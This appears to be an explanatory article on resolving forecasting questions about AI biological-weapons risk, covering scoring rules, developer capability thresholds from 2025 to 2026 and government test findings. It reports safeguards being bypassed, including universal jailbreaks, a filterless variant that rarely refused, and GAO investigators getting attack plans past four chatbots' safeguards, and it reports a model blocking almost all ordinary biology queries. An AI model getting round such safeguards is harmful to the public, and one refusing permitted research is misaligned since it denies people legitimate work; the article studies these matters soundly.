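# Using AI developers' safeguard declarations and government findings to resolve forecasting questions about biological risk

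## Why forecasters look to official statements to settle questions about AI and biological weapons

A forecasting question asks people to put a probability on a future event and specifies in advance what will count as the event having happened. Several public websites run such questions, either as prediction markets, where participants trade shares in an outcome, or by collecting probabilities directly and scoring them. One subject is whether AI systems will help someone build a biological weapon. That is very hard to observe, so question writers often ask instead whether an AI developer will announce that a model has reached a dangerous level of biological ability, or whether a government body will publish a finding about it, both of which are easy to observe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an announcement of this kind in May 2025. That July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System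 Card* announced that the company would treat the new product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry.

### How a question runs from opening to score

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rule that determines which event makes it resolve YES or NO. Metaculus, a platform that collects and combines forecasts from thousands of people, compares these criteria to a legal contract. They usually also name a resolution source, which is the person, body or document whose statement settles the question. The writer also sets a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date, by which the answer should be known. "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question because readers would disagree about what counts as a collapse. Metaculus suggests asking instead for the country's score in a future edition of the *Freedom in the World* report,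 which anyone can look up.

After a source publishes something, someone still has to compare it with the question's criteria, and on Metaculus only the site's administrators can do so. In its competition rules, Metaculus reserves the final resolution to its "sole discretion". The administrators try to follow the written text wherever they can, for the sake of fairness. If two careful people read the same criteria in two reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

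When a question can't be answered, it may be annulled, which in the broad sense means closing it without an answer and scoring no forecasts on it. Since April 2023 Metaculus has divided this into two cases. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or the available material doesn't cover the point. Administrators annul it, in the narrow sense, when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.

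For questions that do resolve, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for YES and 0 for NO:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is YES and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is NO. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

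Squaring matters because it makes the Brier score "proper", meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. In its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus considers a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and rejects it because it is not proper. Suppose someone believes an event is 80% likely. Under the simpler rule, where higher is better, an honest forecast of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty scores 0.80, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average and the false claim of certainty scores 0.20.

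One question provides little evidence of a forecaster's skill. A single YES cannot distinguish a sound forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. Distinguishing them takes many resolved questions, which is one reason very rare events make awkward forecasting questions.

### Why the attack itself makes a poor question

People worry that an AI system will help bring about an attack that kills a great many people. A question writer could easily ask about this directly: "Will an attack with a biological weapon, planned with the help of an AI model, kill more than 100,000 people before 2030?" Resolving that question would be difficult.

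Large human-caused epidemics are so rare that waiting to see whether one happens does little to show which forecaster is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, including epidemics that involve no help from AI. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% and another says 1.5%. If no such epidemic occurs that year, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, a difference too small to matter on a leaderboard. The chance of ten years without one is about 97% if the first forecaster is right and about 86% if the second is, so even a decade without an epidemic would only slightly favour the first.

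An attack might also take time to recognize. Infected people fall ill days or weeks after exposure, and doctors may at first see only an unusual cluster of disease. Investigators then have to rule out a natural source and a laboratory accident to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. A question's fixed resolution date could easily pass before they agreed. Depending on its wording, the question would then resolve as Ambiguous or NO, even though an attack had taken place.

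AI's part in the event is harder still to prove. An investigator would have to show uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Evidence that an attacker had used a chatbot would not establish uplift, since the attacker might have managed just as well with textbooks and a search engine. The investigator would need records of the conversations and a credible account of how the attack would have gone without the chatbot. A company or the police might hold the records, but neither would have to publish them. If the attacker had run a freely downloadable model on a private computer, there might be no company records at all.

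A question writer could let a panel of experts decide how a question resolves. Juan Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, sees some merit in this approach because a trusted arbiter can follow the spirit of a question where precise criteria risk missing the point. But forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event, and a panel judging an AI-assisted attack would have no more evidence than anyone else.

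Forecasters can instead use a proxy, an event that is easier to check and that carries information about the one people care about. They have long used official announcements this way. A Metaculus question on when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022, the day the organisation declared one. Nobody had to judge how bad the outbreak was. An AI developer's statement about a new model is similarly convenient because it is public and dated and has an identifiable author. Such statements are also far more frequent than epidemics, since developers release new models several times a year, so forecasters can build up a record.

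Gil considers a proxy acceptable if it gives substantial information about what the question writer cares about, but he describes a case where the proxy did not match the event. The trading site Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date, and it named the US Department of Defense as the confirming source. North Korea launched the missile, but the department treated the details as a matter of national security and declined to confirm them, so the contract resolved NO. Gil does not think the writers were obviously wrong to rely on the department, since its reports tend to track North Korean launches. Questions that depend on statements from AI developers have the same problem, because they resolve NO both when nothing happened and when something happened but the developer did not disclose it.

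### Safety frameworks, thresholds and the people who decide

The statements that question writers use come from safety frameworks, which are developers' own policies on what safeguards they will apply if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The companies write these policies themselves and revise them when they choose. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counts the frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) now explains its compliance with such laws in a separate document and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. In August,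 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of that framework.

At the centre of each framework are capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. For biology, both companies built their main threshold in 2025 around uplift to people who are not experts:

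- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold "CBRN-3" was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in the biological and chemical category if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats. The comparison is with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A further level, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

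Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions are similar but not interchangeable. Anthropic's covered deployment of the weapon and also included nuclear and radiological weapons, while OpenAI's is about creating the threat and is limited to biology and chemistry.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a given capability level by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not automatically from a test score. It runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores set beforehand that suggest a model may have reached that level, and can follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without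 the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under the 2025 policy, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to tell the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before going ahead. Under the 2026 policy, the same two officers approve the company's risk assessments. The company needs approval from the board and the trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

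One rule in the 2025 policy has caused forecasters particular trouble. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would "act as though" the model had passed it and apply the stronger safeguards. The company could therefore announce new protections without having determined that the model was dangerous. When resolution criteria don't distinguish between a finding that a model has the capabilities in question and a precaution taken because the company cannot rule them out, the resolver has to guess whether the precaution counts.

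The public usually learns of these decisions from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and decisions. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying each major release, though it may redact or summarise them. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate biology sections for the evaluations behind the High and Critical assessments. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its deployed models together and appear every three to six months rather than with each release. If a forecasting question names only one kind of document, the person resolving it can miss a statement in the other.

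### A source with a stake in the answer

When a forecasting question asks whether an AI developer will state that its next model has reached a biological threshold, the developer whose conduct people are forecasting also issues the answer. It built the model, defined the threshold, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and will face the consequences of a positive answer. A national statistics office is more disinterested when it compiles death certificates to count the year's influenza deaths. Its staff make mistakes and publish revisions, but they did not cause the deaths, and they have no stake in whether the total passes a round number unless their government has reasons to shade its mortality figures.

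Declaring that a model has reached a higher risk level places real demands on a developer. OpenAI's rules bar it from selling a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Anthropic expected that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. This doesn't show that either company has biased a determination, and a developer might also have reasons to declare too early. But it does mean that a forecaster has to predict both the model's abilities and the company's decision about them, while the question resolves only on the decision.

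How serious the problem is depends on what the question is about. If it is about whether Anthropic will apply a given set of protections by a given date, the company is the natural source, much as the World Health Organization is for its own emergencies. If it is about whether AI can now help a novice make a weapon, the same announcement is only one piece of evidence, and it comes from a company with a stake in the answer. Even in the first case, the subject of the question controls the result. Gil cites a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, measured by the change in his account's total. During a live stream, someone paid him a few hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted some, which changed the count without making it inaccurate, and several traders made over $10,000.

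Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and argues that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic when choosing outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. But it has committed to a full outside review only when a report both covers models that can automate AI research and withholds important information from the public.

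Some outside testing already happens before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before the public did. It found no distinct step up in biological capability over earlier models. In a test about evading screening, an early variant running without the system-level filters rarely refused requests, but an updated variant that OpenAI then supplied refused them all. Forecasters could use SecureBio's findings to resolve a question about benchmark results or refusal rates without relying on OpenAI's word. They would still need OpenAI's statement to resolve whether the model counts as High, because the Preparedness Framework leaves that decision to OpenAI.

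## What Anthropic and OpenAI declared in 2025, and what developers declare now

News reports often describe a new model as having "reached ASL-3" or as "rated High" for biology. Up to five separate events can lie behind such a phrase, and a forecasting question normally turns on only one of them:

- A test result is a score on an evaluation. Developers print these in the evaluation sections of a system card, and outside testers such as SecureBio publish their own.
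- A threshold determination is the developer's statement that a model has, or has not, reached a capability threshold. It usually appears in the summary of the system card, and Anthropic may also put it in a Risk Report.
- Precautionary treatment is the use of a threshold's safeguards without such a determination. It appears in the same places as a determination, and only the wording tells them apart. "We treat the model as" and "we cannot rule out" are the usual signs.
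- Activation is the point at which the safeguards start to operate. Anthropic gave it a report of its own in May 2025, while OpenAI described it in the system card.
- Release is the day people outside the company can use the model. The launch announcement gives the date and describes who gets access.

All five can fall on one day but don't have to. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on some proxy tests for biological weapons work. Anthropic determined that the model was still far enough below the threshold to release under its baseline protections, ASL-2. For the next model, Claude Opus 4, it activated the stronger ASL-3 protections without determining that the model needed them.

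### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, 22 May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025, together with a system card for both, an announcement about ASL-3 and the longer activation report. It worded the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, in two ways that day. In the system card, Anthropic used its policy's wording, under which a model must help people to create or obtain CBRN weapons *and* deploy them. In a footnote to the activation report, it wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helps only with production would meet only the second wording, so anyone who copies the threshold into resolution criteria has to choose between the two.

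Anthropic also gave two accounts of its decision. In the system card, it attributes the protections to tests that could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities. In the activation report, it explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7 it had decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it might need them and to start improving them early. The accounts are compatible, since a company can plan a precaution and then find that the tests support it. But a forecaster who watched only the test results would have missed much of the reason for the activation.

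Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations, in which a low score suggests that the model is below a threshold but a high score doesn't establish that it is dangerous. "Rule-in" evaluations, which are designed to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run and typically need trials with human participants.

Anthropic did run one such trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The participants came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% (± 13 points) for the control group, 42% (± 11) with Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13) with Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70× for Sonnet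 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4, compared with 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 under the same updated rubric.

According to Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep risk at acceptable levels, and one of 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the cut-off to rule out ASL-3. A forecast of the decision based only on the published cut-off would therefore have been wrong.

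The trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below either cut-off. If each average moves by its stated margin, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3× to 6.3×. With the control group averaging 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4×, so no model could have reached 5×. Every participant made critical failures, and Anthropic regards written planning exercises as a much weaker test than real conditions, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

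The other evaluations gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling ASL-3 out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff probed the models for three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the acquisition process, but also errors by the models that would have defeated many real actors. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

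However, Opus 4 outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. SecureBio's virology questions were no longer informative because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%.

Anthropic determined that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold and that neither Sonnet 4 nor Opus 4 was near ASL-4, which then concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. On a test of creative biology, for instance, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 0.41, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either score. Anthropic made no determination on whether Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, and called the deployment "a precautionary and provisional action". Three weeks later, *Do the biorisk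 evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quoted that passage while examining whether such tests measure what an amateur could do with a model.

The activation itself was much more definite. Its main component was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safety measures. Anthropic also added after-the-fact monitoring, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users with legitimate work. It listed more than 100 security controls to keep sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the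 numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without these protections.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. A question on whether Anthropic would activate ASL-3 could therefore have resolved YES in May and stayed YES even if the company had announced in August that the protections were unnecessary.

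### OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent as High, 17 July 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI warned publicly that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold in biology. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI said in the system card that it would treat the launch as High and activate the associated safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. That description of the High threshold is looser than the definition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

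ChatGPT agent scored about the same on the written tests as o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's from May, which came from the hardest variant of SecureBio's virology questions, where experts averaged 22.1%. On 108 questions about faults in published laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other OpenAI model tested, but below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, but below the 80% that the experts' most common answers would have earned.

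Outside experts at SecureBio found more cause for concern. Eight staff members judged the agent roughly level with o3 on most tasks and better on those that involve finding and combining many sources. They chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio also considered some of the agent's new abilities particularly useful to a malicious actor.

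OpenAI asked seven more specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried and saw potential for significant uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. The High threshold, however, concerns novices. The specialists thought novices would still need practical skill and critical judgment, because the model gave wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. They were most concerned about a resourceful novice who persisted.

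OpenAI based its decision on the trend across several models. Earlier ones had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the company believed that several improvements together could bring a model to High even though each might look minor by itself. Anthropic had raised a similar worry in May about its creative biology test, where gradual gains could make it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. This reasoning is sensible for a company choosing safeguards, but it makes the date of a declaration hard to forecast because no particular score triggers it.

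### What the two companies declare in late 2026

More than a year later, OpenAI still hedged on biology in one section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, but not in another. The summary of preparedness findings says the company "determined" that the model reaches High in the biological and chemical category. The biology section concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that further laboratory uplift studies may change this conclusion. Someone resolving a question on whether OpenAI had determined that a model was High could find support for either answer in the same document.

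The conclusion relied mainly on four tests of laboratory know-how, alongside outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. Each test had an indicative threshold drawn from the performance of human experts:

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Faults in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
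| Practical know-how, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above their thresholds. It scores refusals as correct answers, reasoning that its models learn to decline some questions they could have answered. Without that adjustment, GPT-6 Astra passes only two. SecureBio excludes refusals, which gave a pre-release version of the model 57.8% on the virology questions. A forecasting question about "the model's virology score" could therefore have had three answers, and it would need to specify how to treat refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring the know-how test and the unpublished protocols test because they may have become too easy to show further progress.

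OpenAI has not declared any model Critical in biology, the level for helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. It tested GPT-6 Astra on four tasks that involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. The model came closest on a task about the shells of viruses used to deliver genes, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. On the other three tasks, the better result from two versions of the model was 0.40 against 0.60, 0.45 against 0.75, and 12.58 against 9.40, where lower is better on the last. OpenAI describes all four marks as preliminary, and it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. It concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical.

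In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Weeks later, in the September card, it stated that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold. In biology, however, it was still using the precautionary wording of July 2025.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rates both as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. SecureBio's test results are consistent with an unchanged biological rating. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology questions, some three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on highly specialised biological knowledge. OpenAI may rate a model High because it has determined that the model belongs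 there or only as a precaution, so a forecasting question that depends on the difference should refer to the wording of the card's biology section.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on the lower threshold. By 2026 it was reporting against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June, Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5 in July. On 1 September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote instead that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". It explained that this means the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon.

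That is a threshold determination, although Anthropic held it "with some uncertainty". It doesn't settle every question written in terms of CBRN-3, because CB-1, as Anthropic summarises it, covers synthesis but not deployment, and does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic has continued to judge that its models do not cross the CB-2 threshold, but with less confidence. In June it reached that conclusion for Mythos 5, calling it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is close to the 2025 description of ASL-4 as substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, which Anthropic then considered far off. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.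 In September the company described CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which it sees as the limiting factor in developing such weapons, and judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short.

Much of the evidence for that last judgment comes from tests that people carry out, which are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes this dependence. To its authors' knowledge, the latest automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced was in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May. A forecaster predicting when Anthropic will declare CB-2 therefore has few published scores to extrapolate from and depends heavily on the company's account of what its experts found.

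Safeguards have also changed separately from thresholds. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Claude Mythos is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August. It did so to reduce false alarms, and it continued to bar dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A question on whether Anthropic would "relax its biological safeguards" could have resolved YES on that news, even though Anthropic had not found the model any less capable.

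Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its current pair of models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) offers Fable to everyone with the safeguards in place and invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Even "release" can therefore be ambiguous, because the general public received the model only with safeguards.

### Other developers

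Forecasters have less evidence for questions about other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The comparison covers only human trials, so a developer without one might still have run automated tests. Any of these companies may also have declared a threshold since then.

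A question writer cannot apply Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms to other developers. Google DeepMind, for example, has called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but "Critical" there does not correspond to OpenAI's Critical. A question such as "Will another developer reach ASL-3?" has no natural resolution source, because ASL-3 is a set of Anthropic's own protections. The writer would have to name the developer, its own threshold and the document in which it reports on that threshold.

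| Developer | Term used | What was asserted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, CBRN-3 | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3; activated it as a precaution | 22 May 2025 |
| OpenAI | High | Treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence | 17 July 2025 |
| Anthropic | CB-1, CB-2 | Treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1; judged that it was not CB-2, less clearly than for earlier models | June 2026 |
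| Anthropic | CB-1, CB-2 | Treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | CB-1, CB-2 | Judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2 | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | High, Critical | GPT-6 Astra "reaches" High in the summary and is "precautionarily treated as High" in the biology section; not Critical | 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI, as reported by EconoTimes | High | Rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High | 17 November 2026 |
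| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | Each developer's own | No human uplift trial listed by the Future of Life Institute; threshold status not covered | July 2025 |

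## What government bodies publish that could settle a question

A question writer who doesn't want to rely on a developer's word can look for a government finding, meaning a public body's published conclusion about a model, a threat or a developer's compliance. Governments have published a good deal on AI and biology since 2025, but little of it answers the questions forecasters most want to ask. As of early December 2026, no government body appears to have said publicly whether a named model has reached a biological threshold, or to have contradicted a developer's own rating.

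Public bodies test named models, assess the technology as a whole and collect legally required reports. Forecasters can use all of this, but usually to settle narrower questions than whether a model is dangerous.

### Tests of named models

In the United States, the body responsible for this work is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

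In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results, including some on biology. They compared the models with earlier ones on research tasks but did not rate them against a danger threshold. Since the American institute was re-founded, the models named in NIST's list of its work have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai.

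In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it trailed the leading US models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI pools results from many benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory uses many students' right and wrong answers to the same questions to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is. CAISI treats the models as the students and expresses the gap between them in months.

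That evaluation could have cleanly resolved a question on whether CAISI would report a gap of less than six months, but not a question about biological weapons. It covered biology through general science benchmarks such as FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and PhD-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology. NIST notes that OpenAI developed that benchmark, so part of this government finding rests on a developer's test. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, don't help either. In NIST's comparison, seven models scored between 71.2% and 86.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. High scores on such questions show scientific knowledge but are little evidence of whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

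The two institutes have published more usable findings on cybersecurity. They tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The UK institute concluded that the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. A resolver could answer YES based on that sentence because it names the model, the ability and the conditions. NIST called its own results on Kimi K3 preliminary, so a careful question writer would specify whether preliminary results count.

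Private evaluators publish more material of this kind on biology than government bodies do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing an OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters switched off. That version outscored every earlier model on three benchmarks.

Some publications are only partly governmental. In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise harmful intent in chemistry requests that could also be legitimate. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that it is the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with CAISSI and that government experts informed its scope and question categories. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge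 the risk of models in chemistry. But because Scale published the findings, a question about what "the US government" has found should not resolve on them unless the question's writer said so in advance.

The centre is also working on how to measure uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a first draft of the centre's recommended practices ("SI" stands for super intelligence). This is guidance on method, not a finding about any model. But a question on whether NIST will "publish guidance on measuring uplift" in 2026 would already need a ruling on whether a draft counts.

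In spring 2026, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with two non-biological attack scenarios. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on all four failed to stop GAO's investigators from developing detailed plans. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO labelled the platforms A to D at random, and its public summary does not match letters to names. The published findings could still resolve a question on whether Claude's safeguards had failed, because all four products' safeguards did, but not a question on which product did worst.

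GAO dated its report 16 October but released it to the public on 18 November. If a question had asked whether GAO would "publish" such a finding by the end of October, forecasters would have seen no report by then, and later learned of one dated before the deadline.

### Assessments of the technology as a whole

The broadest official assessment is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Governments started the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But the writers had full discretion over the text, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A question about "a government finding" would therefore need to specify whether this report qualifies.

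The biology chapter contains several figures that anyone could check:

- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.
- Among the highest-performing AI tools built specifically for biology, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.
- Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in another survey had any safeguards.

The evidence is much less definite on whether AI raises the risk of an attack. Bengio and colleagues found that early uplift studies showed no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, while a more recent study found that AI helped substantially. They thought larger studies were needed and wrote that substantial uncertainty remained about the overall level of risk. If a question had asked whether the report would "conclude that AI provides meaningful uplift", one resolver could have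 cited the recent study for YES and another could have cited the uncertainty for NO.

The recent study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* is Anthropic's own trial with Claude Opus 4, and the report's chart comparing model performance with that of experts uses figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A forecaster who treats the report as independent confirmation of the developers' claims is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice.

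UK AISI has more first-hand evidence. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it found that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as people with only the internet. It also measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A question could resolve on whether the next edition gives a higher or lower figure. But the institute reports trends across the systems it has tested and doesn't rate each model, so its findings can't settle whether a particular model is High.

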